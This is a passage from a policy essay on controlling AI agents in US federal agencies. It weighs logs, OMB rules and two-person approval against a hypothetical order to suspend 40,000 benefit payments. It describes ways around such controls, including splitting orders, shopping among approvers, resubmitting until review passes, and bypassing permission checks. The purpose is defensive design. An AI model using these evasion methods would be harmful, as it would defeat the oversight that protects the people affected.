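Logs can also discourage candid advice, a problem Hamilton did not mention. The agency head should ask the AI for every weakness in her legal position before she acts, but she may not ask if a hostile committee can read the answer next month. DiNapoli points out that a president's deliberations with an AI model raise issues of executive privilege, the doctrine under which presidents withhold confidential advice. He also thinks the Presidential Records Act may cover some of the model's records, and that Congress could fund the model only on condition that its prompts, outputs and logs are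 preserved. These points are compatible because the law can require an official to keep a record without letting everyone read it immediately.

Suppose the hold also catches 2,000 honest claimants. The agency head says the approver cleared the list, and the approver says he relied on her summary. This resembles the quarrel over New York's appointments, and it can happen even when both acted in good faith. Shared responsibility may make such errors more likely if each expects the other to check the list.

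Finally, a faction can capture the approvers. Someone who can block the hold can also demand something in return for allowing it, such as an end to the agency's inquiry into a friendly contractor. Requiring more approvals doesn't necessarily help, because if all five approvers must agree, a faction needs to capture only one of them.

Holding actions for approval delays every lawful order that is held, but it helps only when somebody tries to abuse power. This is a good reason to require approval for few actions, mainly those that are hard to reverse.

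### Deciding and observing

Hamilton believed that a plural executive deprives the people of their two greatest safeguards against abuse, which are the restraint of public opinion and the opportunity to discover misconduct "with facility and clearness" so that they can remove or punish whoever is responsible. His argument against shared power equally supports keeping records.

Hamilton argued that a single head is safer than a council because the public watches one person more closely. If AI agents replace the staff who might have revealed what an agency head did, the public will have only her to blame but may never learn what she did. Anyone who accepts Hamilton's argument should therefore want a log that she cannot alter, read by someone she does not control.

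Sharing a decision and observing it impose very different costs on the lawful order:

| Cost | Another person must approve the action | Outsiders can read a record of it later |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The action waits for the approver | Almost none |
| Unelected veto | Yes | No |
| Leaks | Possible before the action | Mostly after the action |
| Guarded advice | Some, if the approver sees the discussion | The main cost |
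| Blurred blame | Likely | Less than without a record |
| Capture by a faction | Approvers can trade their consent | Readers can disclose selectively but cannot block |

Hamilton also valued secrecy, but as a way to get things done. Keeping a record sealed until an operation ends preserves most of that benefit. Officials would still give more guarded advice, knowing the record would later be opened, but how much more guarded is a guess.

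Even a complete log does not stop an official from acting, and it deters only officials who expect to suffer for what it reveals. Bhagwat and Brownstein (2025), in *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, concede that presidential control of independent agencies would bring more political accountability than exists now. But voters judge presidents on their broad record, so one night of suspended payments would probably not decide an election, and a president in a second term faces no further election. Someone with some power to act on the log, such as a court, has to read it.

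Hamilton's objection largely does not apply to limits that Congress writes in advance. He wanted deliberation in the legislature, and he expected resistance to end once a law passed. If a statute forbids matching tax records against travel records, the agency head remains in sole charge of everything the law still allows.

### Madison's reply

The usual reply to Hamilton is James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, published five weeks earlier. Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but internal evidence points to Madison. Madison agreed that dependence on the people is the primary control on a government, but wrote that "experience has taught mankind the necessity of auxiliary precautions". He argued that officeholders need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist one another. He thought this also applied to lower offices, where the constant aim is to arrange them so that each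 can check the others.

Madison also argued that, for a check to be real, the members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and neither should depend on the other for pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, because permanent tenure soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. An approver who meets these conditions is outside the agency head's command, and Hamilton objected to making an executive depend on that kind of consent.

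The two men's views conflict less over an agency head than over a president. An approver in the Justice Department could refuse the benefits order without fear of the agency head, and the executive would remain united because both officials would still answer to one elected president. This arrangement fails if the president wants the payments stopped. Only someone beyond the president's control, such as a judge, can then provide the check, and Hamilton's objection applies in full.

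Madison thought that the legislature naturally dominates in a republic and that the executive might need strengthening against it. The premise of legislative dominance has held up poorly. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force and argues that every administration since Ford's, of either party, has claimed expansive executive authority.

Madison also worried that a president with an absolute veto over legislation might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A second approver could fail in both ways, by approving doubtful requests for months and then blocking a lawful one in an emergency for reasons of his own.

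## The case for rules made inside the executive branch

The executive branch can write rules for its own use of AI and have AI officers, review boards and lawyers apply them. This is a middle position between requiring outside approval and leaving a single commander unchecked. All of these people answer to the president, so Hamilton's objection to a council that can block the executive mostly does not apply. Agency heads are still constrained, because they must follow White House rules that they cannot change.

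The administration defends its rules mainly as a way to make government more efficient. When it announced them in April 2025, Lynne Parker, a senior official in the White House science office, said they would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025). Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, added that they would increase public trust. A better argument is that the people who know an agency's systems are well placed to check them, and that OMB can direct every agency at once without waiting for Congress.

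### What OMB requires of agencies

The main rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum of 3 April 2025. It applies to all executive agencies, including independent regulators. Its strict requirements cover only high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

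OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include robots that could seriously injure people, crime forecasts, and risk assessments of foreigners who apply for asylum. The entry on benefits covers decisions about continued eligibility, the detection of fraud, and penalties. An agency official can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, but must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary of the decision, and the chief AI officer can reverse it at any time.

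Before it deploys a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data quality, and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. Then an official signs to accept the risk, and OMB wants that official to be at the "lowest appropriate level". Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also give the people affected a prompt human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met these requirements, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them.

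Agencies can avoid these requirements in two ways. First, the chief AI officer can waive any of them for a particular system, after a written finding that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Nobody more junior can grant a waiver. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and recertify it every year. Second, pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB does not define "limited", but it says agencies should still follow the requirements during pilots where practicable.

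M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, which the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. It kept much of the structure, including the chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and the power to grant waivers. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a review for the Federation of American Scientists, compares the two memoranda's safeguards. M-24-10 required the chief AI officer or an advisory board to carry out the independent review, while M-25-21 allows any uninvolved reviewer in the agency to do it. M-24-10 also required plain-language notice to the public, notice to the people affected, and ways for them to opt out of AI decisions that affected their rights. M-25-21 relies more on appeals afterwards and adds an exemption for pilots.

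The loss of notice matters a good deal for something like the benefits order, because someone who knows that an AI system stopped her payments can tell a lawyer or a member of Congress. A smaller loss is that the Trump memorandum dropped the Biden memorandum's suggestion that agencies consider giving their inspector general's office a seat on the AI governance board.

### The benefits order under M-25-21

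On its face, OMB's memo M-25-21 covers the benefits order. The AI agents would decide who is probably committing fraud and then suspend payments, and OMB presumes both uses are high-impact. An agency that followed the rules would have to test the match and assess its effects before stopping anyone's money, and it could hardly do that properly in one night.

But the agency head has several ways to avoid the delay. She could say that the agents only draw up a list and that she makes the decision herself, so their output is not its principal basis. Agencies already have some room to read the definition narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably don't count as high-impact.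 M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. These positions can be consistent, because a tool may help a human evaluator without being the principal basis for the decision. But an official who barely glances at a list of 40,000 names could make the same argument.

She could also rely on an assessment that the agency completed earlier for ordinary fraud detection. OMB requires agencies to update their assessments periodically, but each agency sets its own schedule. They must also reassess a system after a significant modification, which includes a significant change in its scope or purpose, and someone at the agency has to decide whether the travel match is one. Or she could ask the chief AI officer for a waiver. Nearly everyone who might object works for her:

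| Check | Who carries it out | Answers to the agency head? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that the use isn't high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer | Yes | Before the payments stop |
| Independent review | An employee who didn't help develop the system | Yes | Before |
| Acceptance of the risk | An official at the lowest appropriate level | Yes | Before |
| Waiver or pilot certification | The chief AI officer, whom she designates | Yes | Before |
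| Report of a waiver | OMB receives it | No | Up to 30 days after the waiver |
| Appeal | Usually the agency's own staff | Yes | After |

The agency's AI governance board doesn't change this. Its chair is the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, who also reports to the agency head, and OMB doesn't require the board to approve individual systems.

These checks still have some value. A waiver needs a written reason from one identifiable person, who may not want to give a false one. Some chief AI officers would refuse, and the agency head would then have to replace them or ignore the rule, either of which takes time and attracts attention. But an officer who owes her the job is poorly placed to stop her that night, and OMB may not learn of the waiver until a month after the payments stop. The people who lost their payments would have to sue under other laws, because OMB states that M-25-21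 creates no rights for the public.

A more basic problem is that M-25-21 regulates uses of AI, not the instructions officials give it. An agency assesses a fraud detection system once and reassesses it periodically, but does not have to check what officials tell the system to do in between. This made sense for a scoring model that did the same job every day, but an AI agent can take on a new job whenever someone types a request.

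As of early October 2026, OMB does not appear to have issued a memorandum specifically on AI agents, but M-25-21 applies to them because OMB's definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems. The closest thing to a federal rule for agents is security guidance that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and foreign partners released in May, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). The guidance deals with risks such as the new openings agents give attackers, which is a different problem from a legitimate user giving an unlawful order.

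Agencies are already adopting AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports a survey, sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, in which 15% of federal technology executives said their agencies had implemented agents and another 53% said theirs were exploring or piloting them. The tax agency uses agents from Salesforce to process requests in several offices. A Salesforce executive said these agents will not disburse funds or make final decisions. That limit would stop the benefits order if the agency built it into the agents' permissions and the agency head couldn't change them, but the executive's statement doesn't show that either is true.

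### Weapons and national security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and neither did M-24-10. Intelligence agencies also need not follow M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact AI. Other internal rules are supposed to fill the gap, and the best known is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

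The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from several senior defense officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

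The directive requires several officials to approve a type of weapon. This is a form of multi-party authorization, and an internal rule created it without an act of Congress. But the officials don't approve the orders a commander later gives the weapon, and they all serve under the same secretary and president. The directive might keep a badly designed weapon out of service, but it would do much less to stop someone from using a lawful weapon for an unlawful purpose.

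On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, calls for the adoption of AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should also treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

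NSPM-11 also cancelled the previous rules for AI in national security systems, which President Biden had set up through a 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and an accompanying framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the old framework prohibited certain uses and gave agencies concrete steps to protect people's rights, while the new memorandum gives them little guidance on how to do so.

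The new memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It defines the chain of command as one that exists "to accomplish a lawful objective". It leaves the procedures to a policy that OMB and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems were to issue, also by 3 September. That policy should be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate, so it may include some of the same reviews and waivers. It is unclear whether they have issued it, and part of the guidance will be classified in any case. If they haven't, national security agencies have been working since June under broad principles, their own older policies and the general law.

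### Do agencies follow the rules?

The evidence on compliance is mostly about paperwork. Most agencies published their plans for M-25-21 in September and October 2025, roughly on time. Langevin looked closely at four of them. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration described how they would handle waivers but did not disclose whether they had granted any. The Labor Department and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., said they didn't expect to grant any. The Court Services agency was still working out its waiver procedure.

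Agencies gave the high-impact label to about 12% of the uses they listed in their annual inventories for 2025. That figure doesn't show whether they labeled every use they should have, because agencies label their own systems. The Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses.

Langevin also cites a 2023 study, which found that agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules. Nearly half had failed to publish an inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning. The study predates both OMB memoranda and may understate current compliance, since the inventories have grown a great deal. But the reasons Langevin gives for poor compliance remain. Some chief AI officers have their own staff and technical expertise, while others do the job on top of an unrelated one with little support.

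None of this is good evidence about the benefits order. An agency can publish a plan, fill in its inventory and still have a chief AI officer who signs whatever the agency head wants. A list of projects that these officers had refused or delayed against their superiors' wishes would be a useful test, but OMB requires agencies to publish summaries of waivers, not of refusals. The 2026 inventory and the published waivers will at least show whether exceptions are common.

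### What a successor can do

The main objection to internal rules is that the next president can cancel them. M-24-10 lasted just over a year, and NSM-25 lasted less than two years. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which governs how agencies buy language models, will lapse after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

Some of these rules have lasted, though. Directive 3000.09 has survived since 2012 under presidents of both parties. The Trump administration kept the chief AI officers even after it revoked the Biden order that had required agencies to appoint them. This is partly because Congress had acted first. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and requires agencies to post compliance plans every two years until 2036. Another law requires the inventories.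 OMB can change what it requires of agencies, but it can't end the requirements altogether. The notice and opt-out rules were easier to drop.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) raises the subtler objection that a successor might keep the rules and learn to exploit them. Agencies can't use unpredictable AI without stable criteria for which decisions pass review and which get flagged. Those criteria help overseers spot violations, but they also show an insider with bad intentions what will pass. The insider can submit a policy, see what the reviewers object to, and revise it until it passes. Officials with human staff could always do something like this, but they needed many people to cooperate.

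Peterson puts this into a mathematical model. An autocrat who takes office can break the rules openly, or he can look for actions that pass review but still weaken the limits on his power. In the simplest version, the probability that he finds such an action is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

Here x is the amount of government business that goes through AI-assisted review, s is how standardized that review is, and μ₀ is the risk that would exist without it. Stronger safeguards make η smaller. Because x and s are multiplied together, the danger grows quickly when both rise. With invented values of 0.1 for μ₀, 1 for η, and 0.4 for both x and s, the probability is about 23%. If x and s both double, it rises to 52%. Safeguards that halve η would then lower it to 34%.

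Standardization also makes open abuse easier to detect, so more standardization can be protective at first. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks as procedures mature while the insider's advantage keeps growing, so past some point further standardization can increase the overall risk. In the model, a government under pressure to cut costs may expand AI faster than it builds safeguards, and its successors may then undo only part of the expansion.

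The paper contains no data on actual governments, and its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Peterson concedes that clearer rules may shrink the gray area that an insider exploits, and that if they shrink it fast enough, further standardization could stop being dangerous. A flat ban on matching tax records with travel records, for example, would give an agency head very little to learn. The argument is stronger against vague rules that officials apply through a predictable process.

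When Peterson's model treats audit trails, which help outsiders see what happened, separately from standardized approval criteria, the audit trails always reduce the risk. The paper recommends limiting how many versions of a policy a leader can submit, separating the people who evaluate a system from those who operate it, and providing quick remedies for the people harmed. M-25-21 does some of this by keeping a system's developers from reviewing their own work and providing for appeals. But the reviewer and the operators can have the same boss, and nothing limits how often an official may rewrite an assessment and resubmit it.

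For now, Peterson's scenario is probably not the biggest weakness of M-25-21, because a successor doesn't need to study the approval process carefully if he can appoint the chief AI officers who grant the waivers. Agencies also apply the rules so differently that a trick that works in one may fail in the next. Langevin sees this inconsistency as a weakness, but in Peterson's model it offers a little protection. The scenario will matter more if agencies begin using AI systems as reviewers, since an official could then test hundreds of versions of an order in an evening without any colleague knowing.

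### Quick to write, quick to correct

Defenders of internal rules can reply that an administration able to cancel them can also fix them. Trump signed the executive order behind M-25-21 on 23 January 2025, and OMB issued the memorandum ten weeks later. The Pentagon can move faster still. Its chief information officer approved an instruction on AI-assisted software development on 31 August 2026, and it took effect eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. A statute would have taken much longer, and Congress would have struggled to amend it each time the technology changed.

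How quickly the executive branch makes a rule depends on whether the people in charge want it. They wanted faster adoption of AI, and the memoranda promoting it came out within months. OMB has been slower to deal with agents, even though a good rule would not be hard to sketch. A September 2026 FedScoop commentary, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, proposes three levels of control based on what an agent can reach and change. An agent that only gives advice would need ordinary controls. One that takes reversible actions in a restricted setting would need full logging and temporary credentials. An agent that can alter important records or make decisions with legal or financial consequences would need an independent evaluation first, constant monitoring, and a quick way to revoke its access. The agents in the benefits order would belong in the top level.

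Even the top level doesn't address who gives the orders, because the commentary is mostly about agents that malfunction or that attackers exploit. OMB could address this by amending M-25-21 to say that no waiver to suspend benefits takes effect until OMB has received it, and that the independent reviewer for such cases must work for a different agency. Under either change, the agency head's order to stop the 40,000 payments would first have to reach someone she can't fire, though this would also delay lawful orders somewhat. OMB's director could make both changes without Congress, and could waive or withdraw them just as easily if the president wanted the payments stopped.

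## Would requiring a second approver stop abusive orders?

OMB's rules require agencies to assess an AI system, but not the orders officials give it once it is running. Multi-party authorization would fill that gap by requiring separate people to approve a high-stakes order before the system could carry it out.

### How an approval would work

Somebody first has to define which actions need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts each action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage a mistake would do. The software then blocks the most dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives examples of actions that should wait for a person's approval, such as permanently blocking a bank account or releasing sensitive information outside an organization. A benefits agency's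 rule might cover any instruction that stops payments to more than 1,000 people. The rule should describe the effect, not the tool, because an agent may have several ways to stop a payment.

Next, the system records the exact instruction to be approved. In the benefits order, the agent would turn the agency head's request into a proposal listing the 40,000 names, the change to each payment, the records the agent used and the time the change takes effect. The system stores this proposal and calculates a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design in which a gateway that the agent cannot reach shows the stored proposal to the approver, the approver's phone signs the digest, and the gateway runs only the stored version. Without these safeguards, an aide could show the approvers one list and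 run another.

Each approver then logs in with personal credentials, reads the proposal, and approves or refuses it. The approval covers only that text and expires after, say, twelve hours, so nobody can save it for later. If someone adds a name, the code no longer matches and the approvers have to start again. If they don't answer in time, the system can either cancel the action or keep it on hold. For an order that stops people's income, the system should treat a missing answer as a refusal.

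Once enough people have approved, the system gives the agent temporary permission to change those 40,000 payments and nothing else. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests granting access in stages. The agent could read a few records to plan the match, then make a separate request before changing any payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests testing whether withdrawing permission stops actions already under way or only later ones. If an approver notices a mistake overnight, that difference affects how many people still get paid in the morning. The system also logs the instruction, the approvals and the agent's actions in a record that officials should not be able to alter.

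Anyone who can edit the list of covered actions or the list of approvers can disable the safeguard, so those changes should need the same approvals as a mass suspension. A second approval also doesn't make an unlawful order lawful. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority behind it.

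### Two-person rules already in use

The US military does not let anyone handle a nuclear weapon alone. In a missile launch center, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. These rules don't bind the president, who can order a launch on his own authority. The crew checks whether the order is authentic, not whether it is wise. The two-person rule therefore protects well against a rogue officer but poorly against an abusive order from the top.

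Banks use a similar rule, called dual control, in which one employee enters a large transfer and another releases it. Some IT departments require two administrators to confirm a bulk deletion. These rules mainly catch mistakes and staff fraud. They work partly because management wants them to, but in the benefits order, the person at the top is trying to get past the check.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies this idea to AI systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. An organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. Both may work for the same organization, and one may be the person who operates the system. EU or national law can lift the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that two checks would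 be disproportionate. These are the areas where a government is most likely to detain or deport someone because of a match. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirement until 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

### How many approvers, and how independent

Suppose, for illustration, that each approver passes 20% of abusive orders and wrongly refuses 5% of lawful ones. If two approvers decide independently and both must agree, the rule lets through 4% of abusive orders (0.2 × 0.2) and blocks 9.75% of lawful ones (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). Requiring only two of three approvers to agree would block far fewer lawful orders but let through more abusive ones.

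Two approvers who share a boss, or who read the same misleading summary, don't decide independently. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if one approver's decision reveals nothing about the other's and 1 if they always agree. With correlation ρ, and probability p that each approver passes an abusive order, the probability that both pass it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each approver passes an abusive order 20% of the time and their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, both pass it with probability 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Once one approver has passed the order, the other passes it 60% of the time, instead of the 20% expected if their decisions were independent.

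| Rule | Abusive orders that pass | Lawful orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 5% |
| Two of two, independent | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two of three, independent | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Two of two, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |

Adding approvers does little to fix this. In a simple model with a correlation of 0.5, half the time all the approvers follow the same cue, such as a phone call from the agency head, and half the time each decides alone. Three approvers who must all agree then pass 10.4% of abusive orders. Adding more never brings the figure below 10%, because the approvers act as one person whenever they all follow the cue. Two independent approvers would pass fewer abusive orders than a hundred of these.

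The rule must also stop the agency head from asking one approver after another until enough agree. If she can ask ten independent approvers and needs any two to agree, an abusive order passes 62% of the time, even though each approver is as careful as before. The system should assign the approvers, or the rule should name them in advance, and a refusal should still count against the order if she takes it to someone else.

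### Who picks the approvers

Since the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, American law has required something like a second approver for computer matches. As enacted, the law requires a written agreement before one agency shares records with another for a match that checks who qualifies for benefits. The agreement must state the legal authority, the records involved and the expected savings. The Data Integrity Board of each federal agency involved must approve it, and it takes effect no sooner than 30 days after two congressional committees receive a copy. Before an agency suspends anyone's payments because of a match, an officer or employee must independently verify the information. The agency must also notify the person and normally allow at least 30 days to contest the finding.

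A Social Security Administration (1997) policy page repeats the duties to verify and give notice, though the board may waive verification for some limited information about identity and benefit amounts. The system also covers large programs, some of which match millions of records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*.

These rules would probably make the benefits order unlawful if the agency carried it out overnight. The act exempts some matches of tax information, such as those for tax administration or intercepting refunds, but stopping benefits because of travel records doesn't look like any of them.

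The approvers are less independent than the procedure suggests. The agency head designates the senior officials on the board. The agency's inspector general is also a member but cannot chair it. If the board refuses an agreement, OMB's director can still approve it if he finds it lawful, cost-effective and in the public interest. His approval takes effect 30 days after he reports it to Congress. The waiting periods may protect people better than the board's vote does, because they give others time to object.

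The act also works only if officials obey it. If the agents already have access to both sets of records, the software will run the match whether or not the board has met.

A recent dispute over tax records shows how a separate agency can fail as an approver. After Watergate, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayer information with other agencies unless their requests met strict conditions. When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asks for an address for a criminal investigation, the IRS is supposed to check that the request meets those conditions.

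In July 2025 the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. Its procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026). The IRS had released 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the procedure. In February 2026 the judge found that the IRS had broken the tax code about 42,695 times, Law&Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information* reported. Some of the requests the IRS granted listed the address as "Unknown Address". ICE had named the same contact person for every request, according to MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026).

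In September 2026, an appeals court kept in place a block on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE, writing that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The ruling was on a preliminary order and held only that the procedure was "likely contrary to law", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. In February, a different panel of the same court had refused to stop the sharing at the request of other plaintiffs. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*, that panel held that the law lets the IRS disclose addresses in response to a valid request, but gave no opinion on whether the agencies' agreement was legal.

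The IRS was separate from ICE, had its own staff and was legally required to check ICE's requests. But both agencies answered to the same president, and the IRS had turned its check into a software rule that almost any entry could satisfy. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over the agreement, but the sharing went ahead. A second approver for the benefits order would need to be a person who reviews it, preferably one the president can't easily replace.

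### Do approvers notice a bad order?

Studies of people who approve the actions of AI agents give reason to doubt the invented 20%, at least when requests come often. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask developers for permission before it runs a command. They approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most were probably harmless, so the company also tested 1,053 paid participants, replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If two people had to approve each order independently, and each refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones, about three-quarters of the dangerous orders would pass.

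Anthropic had a reason to emphasize human failure, because it ran the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Even so, these limitations probably don't fully explain such a low refusal rate. An automated check might help an agency by screening orders before a person sees them, but whoever controls the check could change what it lets through. A more useful finding for agencies is that developers rejected 39% of the overall plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to think harder when asked to approve the whole job.

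Habit also seems to grow over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 developers who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The developers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They made 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the AI code improved, which could justify the reduced scrutiny. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver.

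Rules written in advance would spare people requests for permission at each step, but users may write them badly. Among the first 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users' own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task needed) than asking for permission at each step did. Lawyers who draft an agency's rules might do better.

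Whether a second approver stops a forbidden request also depends on what the approver is shown. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve requests each from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the forbidden requests. A second group, who also saw the restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, approved 32.5%. A third group, who saw the same facts plus a sentence stating the combined effect, approved 24.2%, though the gap between the second and third groups could be chance. Better information also made people a little more suspicious of legitimate requests, with approval falling from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the combined statement.

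Two independent approvers who performed like the best-informed group would pass 5.8% of forbidden requests and block 26.3% of legitimate ones. The first figure is close to the one in the invented example, but the second is nearly three times as high. Trained officials would probably do better than unpaid volunteers recruited on social media, but requiring two of them to approve could still block more lawful orders than the example suggests.

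None of these studies tested whether people refuse a superior. An approver in the benefits order must notice the problem and then refuse the agency head, perhaps at some risk to his career. If he notices the problem three times in four and refuses in half of those cases, he approves 62.5% of abusive orders. Two such approvers acting independently would both approve 39%.

The evidence on habit supports requiring a second approver for only a short list of actions. An official who approves two mass suspensions a year is more likely to read each one than an official who approves fifty changes a day. Forethought also gives a political reason to keep the list short, warning that overly cautious rules could reduce productivity so much that a leader who wants power would find them easier to remove.

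### Splitting an order

An agency head might avoid the approvers by making each order small. If the rule covers suspensions of more than 1,000 people, forty orders for 1,000 people each would stop all 40,000 payments without any approval. The system can prevent this by applying the limit to a running total across every instruction, agent and official for, say, a month. But the total will include routine, lawful suspensions, so the agency has to set the threshold above its normal monthly number, and an official could still order extra suspensions without approval until the total reaches the threshold.

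An abusive order is harder to catch when someone splits it into different kinds of steps. In separate instructions, an official might tell the agents to read tax records to correct addresses, compare travel dates for a statistical report, and suspend payments to everyone on an attached list. An approver who sees only the last instruction would not know where the list came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested this kind of problem with a scenario in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. Even with the best display, volunteers approved 22 of 80 requests of this type, compared with 7 of 40 in which the violation was visible in the request.

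Their remedy is software that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When the researchers let it block actions, one agent completed 5% of forbidden actions, down from 43.3%. In the benefits order, such software could show the approvers that the list came from tax records obtained for another purpose. But the tests used restrictions that the user had stated in plain words, and the law on tax records is much more complicated.

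### Emergency overrides

The 1988 act has something like an emergency override, which lets an agency skip the notice period if it determines that waiting could harm public health or safety. The agency makes that decision itself, so its head could try to stretch the exception to cover the benefits order. But the agency would still have to verify the information first, which it couldn't do for 40,000 people overnight.

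An override is safer if it permits less than an approved order would. If thieves control the 40,000 accounts, for example, the agency only needs to keep the money from leaving. The override could let the agency's head hold the payments for 24 hours. It would alert the approvers and an outside body at once, and release the money automatically unless the approvers confirmed the hold. She should not be able to renew the hold alone. If she used it for an abusive order, 40,000 people would get their money a day late. Some of them would suffer, but far less than from a suspension with no end date.

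People come to rely on shortcuts. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about the commands it runs. If an agency used its override every week, the approval rule would have little effect. Publishing the number of overrides and the reason for each would at least let Congress see when that happened.

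### The benefits order with two approvers

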